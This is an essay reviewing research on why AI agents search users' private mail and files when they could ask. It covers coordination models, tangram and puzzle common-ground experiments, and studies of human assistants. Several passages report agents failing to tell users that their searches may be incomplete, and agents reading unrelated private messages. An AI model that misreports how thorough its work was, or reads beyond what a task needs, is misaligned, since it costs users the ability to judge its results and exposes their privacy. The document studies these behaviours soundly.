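A user may have several agents waiting for answers at once, so each question delays the others. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates this delay for every pair of tasks and adds it to the penalty for asking. For example, suppose two tasks can't continue until the user answers, the user is available half the time, and each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The user should answer the more urgent question first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the user adds a penalty of 2.

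They tested the policy on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, for which they could also calculate the lowest possible cost. The policy's cost was 0.07% above that minimum on average. It was 18% lower than the cost of a rule that always asks about the most urgent task, and 29% lower than that of a rule under which each agent finishes its other work, searches once and then asks.

The case study used a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, to carry out sets of four purchases. For each purchase, the agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that met a delivery deadline it hadn't been told. The agent could search, which returned six documents, or ask a scripted user.

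The coordinated policy made the most difference when the user was available only a quarter of the time and searches carried a high penalty. It made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set of tasks, while a version that ignored the other tasks made no searches and asked 4.0 questions. Its average saving over that version was 11.2%, close to the 9.4% the model predicts, but there were only ten sets and the saving varied widely among them. When searches carried a high penalty but the user was always available, the policy made no searches.

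Agents can therefore end up reading more when they try to spare a shared user's attention. Across the case study, the agents' 367 searches returned 2,202 documents, 91 of which contained the deadline they needed. This ratio reflects the test's design rather than real mailboxes, but the model would apply in the same way to 2,202 private letters.

### Known probabilities

The model assumes that the agent knows *p*, α and *a*. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of giving it wrong values, for example by halving *p*. Across 144 sets of four tasks, the average cost rose from 0.10% above the optimum to at most 0.74%. The worst result for any one set was 10.3% above the optimum, and it occurred when the agent underestimated how often the user was available. The wrong values were only moderately off, and the agent still used the correct formula to update its beliefs after a failed search.

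Language models may not update that way. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Search raised their accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate at which they correctly declined to answer the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. They did worst on questions with missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where that rate fell from 27.7% to 22.0%.

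The models held back from answering more often when the search results showed that there was no answer. A mailbox will seldom contain that kind of evidence, because people don't write to each other to say that nobody has set a spending limit. But the models tested are now old, and they searched Wikipedia rather than private files.

Training can improve a model's sense of when to stop gathering information. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of nearly identical medical conversations. One conversation in each pair ended with an answer that made a diagnosis possible, and the other replaced that answer with a less useful one. The trained models chose better moments to stop.

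Agents also don't always tell the user how thorough a search was. In *MExAS* (2026), where agents searched large document collections, OpenAI's Codex never acknowledged that its search might be incomplete in 184 of 200 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged this in 72 of 100 runs. An agent may have more information about its search than it reports, but the user can't tell whether a missing spending limit was never recorded or the agent didn't find it.

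### Correct searches and answers

The model assumes that whatever the agent finds is right. This held throughout the case study, where the agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the deadline. But the instructions told them exactly which kind of document counted as authoritative, and Wang and colleagues say the case study doesn't test the assumption in general.

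The example of the usual hotel in Lisbon shows how the assumption can fail. The agent asks which hotel the user wants, then finds the eleven confirmations and withdraws the question. Under the model this is a success, but it takes away the user's chance to mention the noisy night. The agent can safely withdraw the question only if the record still reflects what the user wants. Otherwise it should leave the question open and include what it found.

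The user's answer may be wrong or incomplete too, for instance if they haven't yet seen what flights cost.

The model doesn't let the agent guess, either, though real agents do. *AcCoRD* examined 30 failures on simulated household tasks and 30 on tasks in everyday apps. In 8 of the household failures and 11 of the app failures, the agent had acted before getting information it needed. Wang and colleagues suggest adding an option to guess and redo the work if the guess is wrong. This would sometimes reduce both questions and reading, but at the risk of a bad booking.

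### Knowing what is missing

Each task in the model lacks one requirement, and the agent knows which one is missing. But the request "Sort out my Lisbon trip" leaves out at least seven requirements and doesn't list them.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability using problems with one or more necessary facts hidden. In the logic problems, models almost always noticed that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right pair of facts to ask about more than 40% of the time, and telling models how many were missing helped only a little. Models also often stopped asking too early.

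Newer agents still have trouble with a harder version of the task. *SLR-Eval* (2026) gave 23 agents real design proposals from software projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, and compared the problems they raised and the fixes they suggested with those from the projects' own reviewers. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the criteria were not met by any agent. The agents could read the code and past proposals, but the reviewers had worked on their projects for 4.3 years on average. That experience resembles the human assistant's advantage, although the benchmark doesn't separate it from general skill in design.

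*LHAW* (2026), a study of incomplete instructions for long tasks, similarly concludes that agents lack reliable ways to recognise missing information.

These failures don't all lead to more reading. An agent that notices only the missing dates and hotel will look those up and book the trip, without searching for a spending limit or asking about one. An agent that senses that something is missing but can't identify it can't estimate *p* or α for any particular answer, so it can't use the formula to decide when to stop. It might give up early or read whatever mentions Lisbon.

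## Experiments on how pairs build common ground

The human assistant can act on "Sort out my Lisbon trip" because they have organised trips with the user before. Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured how this kind of shorthand develops, often by having two people talk about shapes that have no names. More recently, researchers have replaced one or both people with an AI model.

### How descriptions get shorter

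Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer reported in 1964 that people who repeatedly refer to the same figure use fewer and fewer words, but only if the listener can reply. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) built on this finding.

In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's own experiment, eight pairs of students sat at tables with a screen between them. The two students in each pair had identical sets of 12 cards, each showing an abstract figure made from the seven pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time, and all six rounds together took about 25 minutes.

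One director began by describing a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round, the description had become "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number of turns they took fell from 3.7 to about one. Matchers asked for more description in 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the sixth.

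Descriptions can also get shorter because fewer cards are left to confuse with the right one. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words for each successive card, but by the sixth round the drop was only 0.4 words. If only the number of remaining cards mattered, the drop would have been the same in every round. The pairs seem to have relied on names they had already agreed on.

Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested whether practice or tiredness could explain the shortening. In their game, 151 pairs described ten figures. Five came up in every block, and the other five only once each, at different points. Pairs became quicker, briefer and more accurate mainly on the repeated figures, so getting used to the game can't fully explain the shortening.

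Before and after the game, both partners also described 20 figures they never discussed with each other. These descriptions became slightly more alike, especially for figures that resembled the ones they had discussed. By analogy, five years of arranging trips to Lisbon should help the assistant a little with a first trip to Porto and hardly at all with a tax return.

The shortening is well established. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark describe a pair who cut their description of one figure from 54 words to 4, and they list several other studies with the same pattern. In one of these, Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark (1987) studied conversations between experts and novices, who start with unequal knowledge, as a user and a new agent do.

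These games show how a shared history shortens requests. The Lisbon request is like a sixth-round description, except that a new agent receives it in the first round. But the games can't show how an agent with access to files would handle such a request. A matcher who didn't understand "the ice skater" could ask or guess, but had no records to search. The right card was always on the table, and none of the cards was private. To study reading, experimenters could give a new matcher the transcripts of the director's earlier games and count how many the matcher opened before asking a question.

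### Misjudging what a partner knows

Speakers can safely shorten a description only if they know what their partner knows, and they often misjudge this. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews two sets of experiments by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss. In a 1991 study, speakers who described abstract figures overestimated how much knowledge they shared with others. In a 1992 study, people who talked about public figures were often partly wrong about what their partner knew. They tended to start with a minimal description and add to it if their partner didn't follow.

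These results fit Keysar's view that people begin from their own viewpoint. They also support the first step in the explanation, that users leave things out. Like these speakers, a user who writes five words may be saying the minimum and waiting to see whether it works. The speakers in the 1992 study could rely on their partner's feedback to correct a wrong assumption, but an agent that silently fills in the missing details from the user's files gives no such feedback.

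### What a shared view replaces

People can also use what they both see instead of talking. Poelitz and colleagues describe experiments by Robert Kraut, Darren Gergle, Fussell and others. In one task, a person repaired a bicycle with someone else's help. Pairs in the same place finished about 25% faster than pairs who were apart. Adding video to an audio link made no significant difference, and a view of the work was often more useful than a view of the partner's face.

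In another task, a helper told a worker how to assemble a puzzle. When the helper could see the worker's progress, the pair used fewer words and did better. They could refer to pieces with phrases such as "that one", and the helper could see straight away when the worker picked the wrong piece. When the experimenters restricted the view, pairs talked more and took longer.

Gergle and colleagues (2013) separated two benefits of the shared view. It gave partners evidence that they had understood each other, and it helped them track their progress on the task. When partners saw the puzzle from different angles, the view was less useful for checking understanding but still helped them track progress.

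In the Lisbon task, an agent could use a shared view by showing the user a draft itinerary as it worked. A user who saw the August dates could correct them without being asked. But the itinerary wouldn't show the agent's footprint.

### Officers who share training and a written plan

Most matching games last less than an hour and involve strangers. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, studied US Army officers, who have much more in common, including the doctrine they learn. A commander's orders include a statement of intent, which explains the purpose of an operation so that subordinates can adapt if the plan fails.

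Four battalion commanders and their staffs wrote orders for a simulated operation. Each battalion's four company commanders wrote their own orders based on these and briefed them back to the battalion commander. The researchers then invented two situations for each battalion that the plan did not cover. In one, the enemy blocked a company from completing its mission. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said what the company commanders should do, and each company commander separately thought aloud about the same problem on video.

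This produced 32 decisions. After watching the videos, the battalion commanders judged that 17 of them (53%) matched their intent. Shattuck and Woods thought this was too generous. Three of the 17 matched only because the officer had misread the situation and happened to choose the right action. Another three differed substantially from what the commander wanted, but the commander accepted them because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, the officers matched their commander's intent in 11 of 32 cases (34%).

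Officers who had served longer under the same commander didn't clearly do better, although with only 16 officers a moderate benefit would be hard to detect. The experiment had no group without a statement of intent, so it can't show how much the statement helped. The researchers also chose situations in which the plan no longer applied, so the 34% figure doesn't measure how often these officers would do what their commander wanted on an ordinary day. Still, the result suggests that shared training and a written explanation aren't enough for people to reliably know what someone else would want in a new situation.

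Part of the problem was that the unsuccessful officers generally didn't refer to the statement of intent they had while they were deciding, whereas the successful ones did. An agent could similarly find every relevant file and then fail to use what it found. A few officers also refused to act until they had more information, like an agent that keeps searching because the next folder might contain the answer.

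Shattuck and Woods also blame the statements. Many specified a method, which didn't help once that method became impossible. They recommend describing the result the commander wants and allowing different ways to reach it. For the Lisbon trip, "book the hotel near the river" is useless if that hotel is full, but the agent could still act on "somewhere quiet within walking distance of the fair."

### Puzzles with a person and GPT-4.1

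Poelitz and colleagues adapted Gergle's puzzle to test whether a person and an AI model build common ground as two people do. The helper saw a pattern of four pieces, and the worker had to recreate it from a set of 24. Forty people each played with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by typing messages, half as helpers and half as workers. In half of the games, the helper received pictures of the worker's progress. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same four pieces in different arrangements, so they had a reason to agree on names for the pieces.

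| Pattern in earlier experiments with people | Result with a person and GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Pairs make fewer mistakes when they share a view | Recurred |
| Helpers use fewer words as the game goes on | Recurred for human helpers with a shared view, but not without one |
| Workers ask fewer clarifying questions as the game goes on | Recurred with a shared view |
| Pairs make fewer mistakes with practice | Did not recur |
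| Pairs talk more when they have no shared view | Did not recur |
| Pairs clarify and correct more when they have no shared view | Reversed: they did so less |
| Partners settle on shared names for the pieces | Mostly did not recur: the vocabulary that both used was small and shrank |

The reversed result is the most worrying because pairs without a shared view made more mistakes and did less to catch them. GPT-4.1's behavior in the chat logs may explain why. When one worker asked "is that right?", it replied that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next piece. It could also lose track of corrections. One helper told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction when the piece came up in the next puzzle. A user might similarly have to tell an agent about the noisy hotel before every trip.

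People adapted more than GPT-4.1 did. The model referred to pieces by numbers from its software, such as "ID 10", and some helpers started using these numbers too, even though they then had to remember them or ask the model for a list. In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) saw a similar adjustment over a longer period, when 32 Hungarian speakers talked to a chatbot in English on three consecutive days. As the speakers' ideas of what the chatbot knew changed, they also changed how directly they spoke and how they dealt with misunderstandings.

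The puzzle study had no pairs of people for comparison, so the human patterns in the table come from earlier experiments, many of which used spoken conversation. Poelitz and colleagues stress that their findings apply to GPT-4.1, the only model they tested. It is now an old model, and a newer one might answer the worker's question or remember the rotation.

### Whether people and models settle on the same words

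Two other studies from 2026 used newer models and did include pairs of people. In both, human-AI pairs did much worse than human pairs, though Poelitz and colleagues cite the studies as evidence that people and AI can converge on shared wording.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing ten tangram figures to each other over five blocks. They compared pairs of two people, pairs of a person and GPT-5, and pairs of two GPT-5 copies. People weren't told whether their partner was human.

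| Pair | Correct choices | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% in the first block, 93% in the last | 20 in the first block, 6 in the last |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% in the first block, about 70% in the last | About 30 in the last block |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% in the first block, 99% by the fourth | 58 in the first block, 56 in the last |

The mixed pairs had trouble partly because people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. People talking to each other mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list shapes and angles. When GPT-5 directed a person, it was also no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, so they don't always keep their messages short when a partner has trouble understanding them.

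In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Messages in mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, but mixed pairs still made more mistakes and shared less wording. People took this version of GPT-5 for a human 59% of the time. A short, familiar-sounding reply from an agent is therefore weak evidence that it has understood.

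The two copies of GPT-5 agreed on wording, but they may not have needed a shared history to do it. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, using 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and recordings of 42 human pairs. They compared how speakers from different pairs described the same figure at similar points in their games, as if those speakers had been partners. The overlap in wording was clearly lower than between real partners for people, but just as high for GPT-5. This is close to the kind of test Keysar asked for, because all the speakers had experience of the figure but only real partners had shared it. GPT-5's agreement with itself seems to come from the task and from both agents being the same model.

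In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures of baskets instead of tangrams. Their 89 pairs played four rounds, with the same partner directing throughout, and could exchange as many messages as they liked. Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% when both partners were people. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round, partly because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Some people tried asking it clarifying questions and gave up. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and didn't improve.

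Two copies of GPT-5.2 also got worse, from 92% to 77%, whereas Jones's copies of GPT-5 had become almost perfect. Members of both teams investigated this difference in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 games with the baskets between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. In half of the games, they gave the models a general instruction to be informative but concise, and in the other half, they explicitly told the models to shorten their descriptions each round.

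With the general instruction, both models stayed wordy. The explicit instruction to be brief cut the number of words by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. Accuracy was high under both instructions, possibly because the models could now see the pictures from earlier rounds, unlike in the first basket study. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, such as reply format, so the order to be brief may not account for the whole reduction.

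Jones and colleagues suggest that models don't shorten their descriptions by themselves because, unlike people, they have no built-in reason to save effort. If the same is true of reading, telling an agent to "read only what you need" might achieve little. A specific rule might work, such as opening one hotel confirmation and stopping if it gives the name. The matching games didn't test this, because the models had no files to open.

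## Observations of human assistants and of people using AI

Assistants in real offices rely on both memory and reading, and part of what they remember comes from years of reading their manager's mail. The Lisbon example has so far simplified this by contrasting an assistant who remembers with an agent that reads.

### Assistants who share their manager's mailbox

For *Working Together Inside an Emailbox*, Muller and Gruen (2005) interviewed 16 assistants to senior managers and executives at a large technology corporation. The interviews covered a typical day, how each assistant and manager communicated about mail, and how the assistant knew when to send mail on the manager's behalf. The assistants' job included making travel arrangements, and all 16 could open their manager's main email account.

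Eight of them said that their manager received over 100 messages on a typical day, and all but two checked the mailbox more or less constantly. One described sorting the manager's new mail into folders by priority, including one for personnel matters and messages from family and friends. This assistant therefore handled the kind of mail that the user going to Lisbon would want an agent to leave alone.

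A manager who gets 100 messages on each of 230 working days a year receives 115,000 in five years. A human assistant who shares the mailbox doesn't read all of them closely, but has probably read far more of the manager's mail than an AI agent would open for one trip. The assistant did that reading over a long time and for many tasks, so the next trip requires little new reading.

The assistants also searched for old messages much as an agent would. They sorted the whole mailbox by name or date, or searched it by keyword. Six relied mainly on this method, and the other ten used it when they couldn't find a message in its folder. But an assistant who remembers the hotel's name can search for that instead of "Lisbon" and avoid the clinic's letter. Memory may therefore reduce reading by narrowing searches rather than replacing them. Muller and Gruen didn't record search terms or count the messages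 each search opened, so their interviews can't confirm this.

Like Ann with her corrected newspaper, the assistants cared about the facts and about what the other person knew, and some of their reading was only for the second purpose. Five regularly looked in the "sent mail" folder to see whether their manager had already replied to something. In nine cases, assistants and managers copied each other on mail they sent. Three assistants said they needed to know whether their manager had read a particular message. The software couldn't show this, so they phoned or wrote to ask.

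Four assistants added notes to incoming messages for the manager to see. In Muller and Gruen's example, the assistant writes at the top of a long invitation that someone wants the manager to give a talk, that the talk falls in the week of a trip to Denver, and that the assistant has declined. The manager learns what the assistant read, how they understood it and what they did about it. An agent that reads eleven hotel confirmations and then just books the hotel gives the user none of this information.

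The same paper describes shared mailboxes at other organisations, where staff had often never dealt with the people who wrote to them. The manager of one customer service centre wanted a database where any employee could look up a customer's past dealings with the company. This fits the idea that people who lack common ground want records to read.

At another company, a clerical worker read all the mail sent to the published addresses of several top executives, who read none of it themselves. The worker mostly forwarded messages to other departments, after looking for the right person in a directory or asking local managers. Nobody checked whether the senders got a reply. So a person without context may also read little and hand the problem to someone else, without knowing whether it gets resolved.

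### Short requests, and when assistants ask

Gruen, Sidner and colleagues, for *A Collaborative Assistant for Email* (1999), interviewed managers and assistants at a large American technology company and watched them go through email together. Assistants frequently carried out several complicated steps in response to one request, which was often brief. They also added information the manager might not have, such as a reminder of where a sender worked. The study is good evidence that people send assistants requests like the Lisbon one, but it gives no figures, so it doesn't show how often assistants misunderstood such requests.

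Many of the senior executives met their assistant every day to go through printed copies of their mail. The executive asked questions, dictated replies and approved letters the assistant had drafted. Five of Muller and Gruen's 16 assistants had similar meetings, and held them by phone when the manager was travelling. These meetings let assistants ask several questions in one conversation instead of interrupting for each one. An assistant who doesn't know the spending limit for Lisbon can save the question for the next meeting, while an agent without a regular meeting has to interrupt the user or find the answer another way.

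In *Assistance*, Erickson, Danis and colleagues (2008) studied administrative assistants, their managers and the people they supported, and noted that researchers had paid almost no attention to assistants' work. In *Intelligent Assistants*, Dhiman, Wächter and colleagues (2022) drew on that study in a review of seven studies of human assistants, including some in operating theatres and classrooms. They reported that the assistants in the 2008 study skimmed email, blocked out time for events, kept track of what was going on and consolidated information for the people they supported. Good assistants also gathered information about those people's preferences.

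Assistants started 53% of tasks themselves, and in 35% of cases someone delegated the task or told them what was needed. Dhiman and colleagues call these percentages of articles, but no fraction of seven articles comes to 53% or 35%, so they are probably percentages of the 40 activities in the review. Either way, much of an assistant's reading comes before any request. This reading builds common ground that later requests can rely on, and it would be hard to match each message to a task.

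Dabbish and Baker, in *Administrative Assistants as Interruption Mediators* (2003), studied a narrower decision, whether to let a caller or visitor interrupt the person the assistant supports. They interviewed six assistants at one university who worked for deans or prominent professors and were known for being good at their jobs. They used the interviews to build a model with 37 rules, 22 of which came directly from the assistants' statements.

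In the model, the assistant first considers how important the visitor is to the professor. Family members and the university's president get in immediately if possible. If the visitor is a close colleague, such as a co-author, the assistant assumes the matter is important. Students, more distant colleagues and strangers have to explain what they want. The assistant then estimates how important a matter must be to justify an interruption. A do-not-disturb sign or a closed door means it must be very important. If the professor is in a meeting, the assistant uses what they already know about its purpose and how confidential it is.

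An assistant who knows which people matter to the professor therefore has one less question to ask. Dabbish and Baker note that assistants have to learn some of this on the job, because each person they support deals with different people. When assistants need to ask, they ask the visitor, which takes none of the professor's time. They can also look through the doorway, which shows them whether the professor is busy but not what the professor is writing. Similarly, an agent could check whether the user's calendar is free on a certain day without opening the entries.

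Questions can also expose private information. If the Lisbon clinic phoned while the user was in a meeting, an assistant who already knew about the appointment could take a message without asking what the call was about.

Dabbish and Baker hadn't yet compared their model with assistants' actual decisions or with what the professors would have preferred. The assistants interviewed were also unusually good or senior. Dabbish and Baker chose people others had praised, and Muller and Gruen found theirs through a council for the corporation's senior assistants. Assistants who often guessed wrong or gossiped about what they read would be less likely to appear in either study.

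A school survey suggests that five years with the same employer is a realistic assumption for the Lisbon example. The National Association of Independent Schools surveyed more than 800 assistants and support staff, and Brenna Foley reports that over half had held their roles for under seven years. Time in the role may overstate how long they had supported the same person, since a new head of school can inherit an assistant.

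### What limits human assistants

None of these studies asked assistants which messages they chose not to open. The checks described in the studies mostly apply to what assistants did with the mail. Managers approved drafts, received copies of outgoing messages and read notes about what the assistant had decided. The assistants in Dabbish and Baker's study also considered the confidentiality of meetings.

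If these offices are typical, people who trust a human assistant may expect the assistant to be discreet about what they read, but not necessarily to read little. The Lisbon assistant can know all about the medical appointment as long as the colleagues don't find out. A user who gives an agent the same access may be relying on the same discretion, without five years of evidence that the agent has it.

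An assistant who has stayed for five years has more shared history than a new one, but usually also more access, more practice and more of the manager's trust. Observing successful pairs can't show how much each contributes. It would help to observe human assistants who have access to someone's mail but no history with that person.

### Human assistants with no shared history

In *EmailValet*, Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues (2013) studied assistants in roughly this position. They hired three people through oDesk, an online freelance marketplace, to read the email of 28 participants for a week and make a to-do list from it. The participants were university students, including six MBA students. Each assistant worked for about 12 of them at once.

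The assistants could see only the 100 most recent messages in each inbox and couldn't search. Participants could also block messages, such as those about banking, or share only certain folders. Participants received about 39 messages a day on average, so 100 messages covered less than three days. For the Lisbon trip, an assistant with the same limit might see the latest message from the trade fair but not the eleven hotel confirmations from earlier years.

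Participants accepted 62.1% of the tasks that assistants created on the first day and 84.8% on the last. The assistants found 68.6% of the tasks that participants wanted on their lists, although participants sometimes added a task before the assistant had got to the message. Assistants missed tasks most often because they didn't know the context. They asked for a short fact file on each participant in future, with details such as profession and place of residence. The human assistant in the Lisbon example would already know both.

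We would expect this improvement if common ground grew during the week. Kokkalis and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that participants gave feedback and assistants learned more about them. For example, after a participant declined a task, one assistant asked in a chat whether to keep making tasks from that sender's messages. But the assistants were also getting more practice, and participants may have become less strict about what they accepted. The study can't separate the effect of reading more mail from the effect of feedback.

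The assistants read 12,321 messages, including some from people who weren't in the study, and created 779 tasks, so at least 93% of the messages led to no task. This shows how much irrelevant mail a helper may see when the request is as broad as "find what I need to do". It isn't a measure of over-reading, because the assistants' job was to check every message.

Kokkalis and colleagues also surveyed 585 people in the United States before the field study. Of these, 38.1% wouldn't share any of their inbox with a remote assistant, and 35.4% would share only a few messages they picked themselves. Only 4.1% would share everything. Those willing to share part of their inbox saw no need to include old mail, and one worried it might contain something they had forgotten.

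However, an agent would find the user's usual hotel in old mail, so the limit that seemed most natural to these respondents would remove many of the records that could make up for missing shared history.

People were less cautious once they had an assistant. Most participants in the field study shared everything or set up broad filters. One blocked messages from a boyfriend, then unblocked them after realising they contained tasks. Eighteen of the 28 participants were uncomfortable at first. Ten of those became more comfortable, and nobody became less comfortable. These participants had volunteered to share their email, so they were probably more relaxed about privacy than the people in the survey.

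The software kept a log of everything the assistants did, including which messages they opened. Participants rarely used the log, and Kokkalis and colleagues suggest that it mainly reassured people. If users treat agents the same way, giving them a log of an agent's activity won't by itself lead them to notice that it has read the clinic's letter.

The assistants sometimes felt uneasy too. One described reading emails between clients and their families as an invasion of privacy, but kept reading because it was part of the job. A person who recognises that a message is private may still open it if the task seems to require it.

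### Talking to a computer or to a person

The comparison between assistants and agents assumes that both get the same five-word request. Gruen and colleagues found that what people say in a request may depend on what they think they are talking to. In a second set of sessions, participants worked on their email while speaking with a researcher who shared control of the software. The more they were asked to treat the researcher as a computer, the more they seemed to limit themselves to low-level commands. They were much more likely to describe their goals when told to treat the researcher as a human helper who understood email and calendars.

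In the Lisbon case, the first approach might produce "Show me Tuesday's message from the airline", and the second "Sort out my Lisbon trip". The low-level command leaves little out, and carrying it out requires only one message. The researchers noticed this difference while running the sessions but didn't formally compare the two approaches. In the 1990s, people also had good reason to expect little from a computer.

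If the pattern still holds, people leave things out because they adjust their requests to what they believe the listener can do, rather than simply out of carelessness. Users will then give an agent that sounds like a competent colleague the kind of requests they would give such a colleague, even if the agent has never seen their calendar. This would support the first link in the explanation, but it would also mean that the size of the gap depends partly on how companies design and advertise their agents.

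### How often chatbots ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chat service. It compared them with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which one person played the assistant.

They had a language model label each turn by what it did for mutual understanding. A clarification clears up what someone meant, a follow-up asks for more information on something already understood, a repair corrects a misunderstanding, and a reformulation repeats a request that didn't work. Three of the researchers labelled 108 messages themselves, and the model's labels matched theirs reasonably well.

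| What happened | Users with an AI model | Users with a person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The user clarified something | 6% of user turns | 3% of user turns |
| The assistant clarified something | 2% of assistant turns | 2% of assistant turns |
| Follow-ups by users compared with assistants | 15.6 times as many | 1.7 times as many |
| The assistant gave more than the user had asked for | 45% of assistant turns | 5% of assistant turns |
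| The user reformulated or repaired a request | 5% and 18% of user turns | 4% and 3% of user turns |

The AI models clarified a third as often as their users did. But people playing the assistant clarified just as rarely as the models, so a low rate of clarification isn't unique to AI and doesn't show that an assistant has misunderstood. The larger differences are in follow-ups and in corrections by users. Asking "Which dates?" about a trip might well count as a follow-up in this scheme, even though it fills a gap in the request. The clarification figures alone may therefore understate how much more often the human assistants asked for missing details.

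The comparison is limited because the conversations came from different sources, and Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues warn that differences between the tasks make direct comparisons difficult. The people playing an assistant in a research project also had no long history with the user, so they don't represent an assistant who has worked for the same person for five years.

Misunderstandings tended to cluster. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns signaled a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the chance that the next would signal one too was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. This looks like Clark and Brennan's fault costs, where one mistake leads to others. Or some requests may have been hard from the start and so gone wrong repeatedly.

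The models often dealt with uncertainty by writing more. A chatbot asked to sort out a Lisbon trip might offer one itinerary for a business trip and another for a holiday, so that at least one would fit. By analogy, an agent with access to a mailbox might read the emails about both trips. The conversations support the claim that models often carry on without asking, but they contain no comparable record of models searching users' private files, so they don't support the claim that models read instead of asking.

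### Why the models asked so little

An earlier study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), gives a possible reason. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation. For each message that person wrote, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version, so both replies started from the same information.

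GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a clarification, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. It never asked for clarification in the emotional support and donation conversations. In the English lessons it asked in 0.57% of messages, compared with 3.77% for the teachers. People rarely asked for clarification, but they were much better at recognising when it was needed.

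The person and the model had the same conversation in front of them, so a difference in what they had read can't fully explain the gap. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues suspected training, particularly preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards answers people rate more highly. People may prefer getting a full answer to being asked a clarifying question, even when the question would have led to a better answer.

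They tested this on the emotional support conversations, using versions of Mistral from before and after preference optimisation. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%, and the model's questions and acknowledgements matched those of the human supporters less often. But clarifications rose slightly, from 0.47% to 0.93%, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. The evidence that this training reduces questions is therefore weaker than the evidence for the overall gap between people and models.

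The researchers also tried an instruction meant to close the gap, but it made GPT-3.5 ask more without helping it judge when a question was useful. Follow-ups rose from 11% to 42% of its messages, well above the human rate of 28%. Clarifications rose only to 1.2%, and didn't come where people had asked for them.

All of these models are old, and current agents may ask questions at quite different rates. The studies still raise a problem for the common-ground explanation. If training discourages questions, an agent may avoid asking even when a question would take less effort than reading. The agent would still need the context the user left out, but its training would determine whether it asked or read to get it.

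### People trying out agents

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use agents that could operate software. The participants used chatbots often but were new to agents. In one-hour video sessions, each person tried two tasks with Operator, an OpenAI agent, or Manus, a similar product. Participants planned a three-day holiday, made slides for a talk, or worked out how best to spend $2,000 on their own development.

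The researchers had also examined how companies advertised 102 products as AI agents. The companies promised that some would act in other software on the user's behalf, and that others would create documents or analyse information and give advice. This advertising may encourage people to approach an agent as they would an experienced assistant, much as the instructions did in Gruen's sessions.

Participants generally completed the tasks, which were deliberately simple, but they ran into five kinds of difficulty. The agents' abilities didn't match what people expected. The agents relied on people's trust without first giving them a reason for it. They didn't adapt to different ways of working together, and they communicated more than people could handle. They also couldn't monitor their own understanding and progress, as productive collaboration requires.

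An agent that can't tell what it has misunderstood should probably check with the user more, but people already found the amount of communication overwhelming. Manus, for example, shows a detailed log of its actions with links to intermediate results. Users could see from a log like that exactly what the agent opened, but only if they read it, whereas the human assistant's note about Denver was three short sentences.

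The holiday task resembles the Lisbon request, except that the participant chose the destination on the spot and had to describe any preferences. The agent had to search travel sites and learn what the participant liked, while the agent in the Lisbon request has to find the user's usual hotel in years of mail. Participants also stayed in the session and explained aloud what they were thinking, which gave the agent much more help than it would get from someone who has gone into a meeting.

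The study had no comparison group because it was meant to find out what difficulties people have. It therefore can't show whether an agent that already knew the participant would have caused fewer difficulties or searched less.

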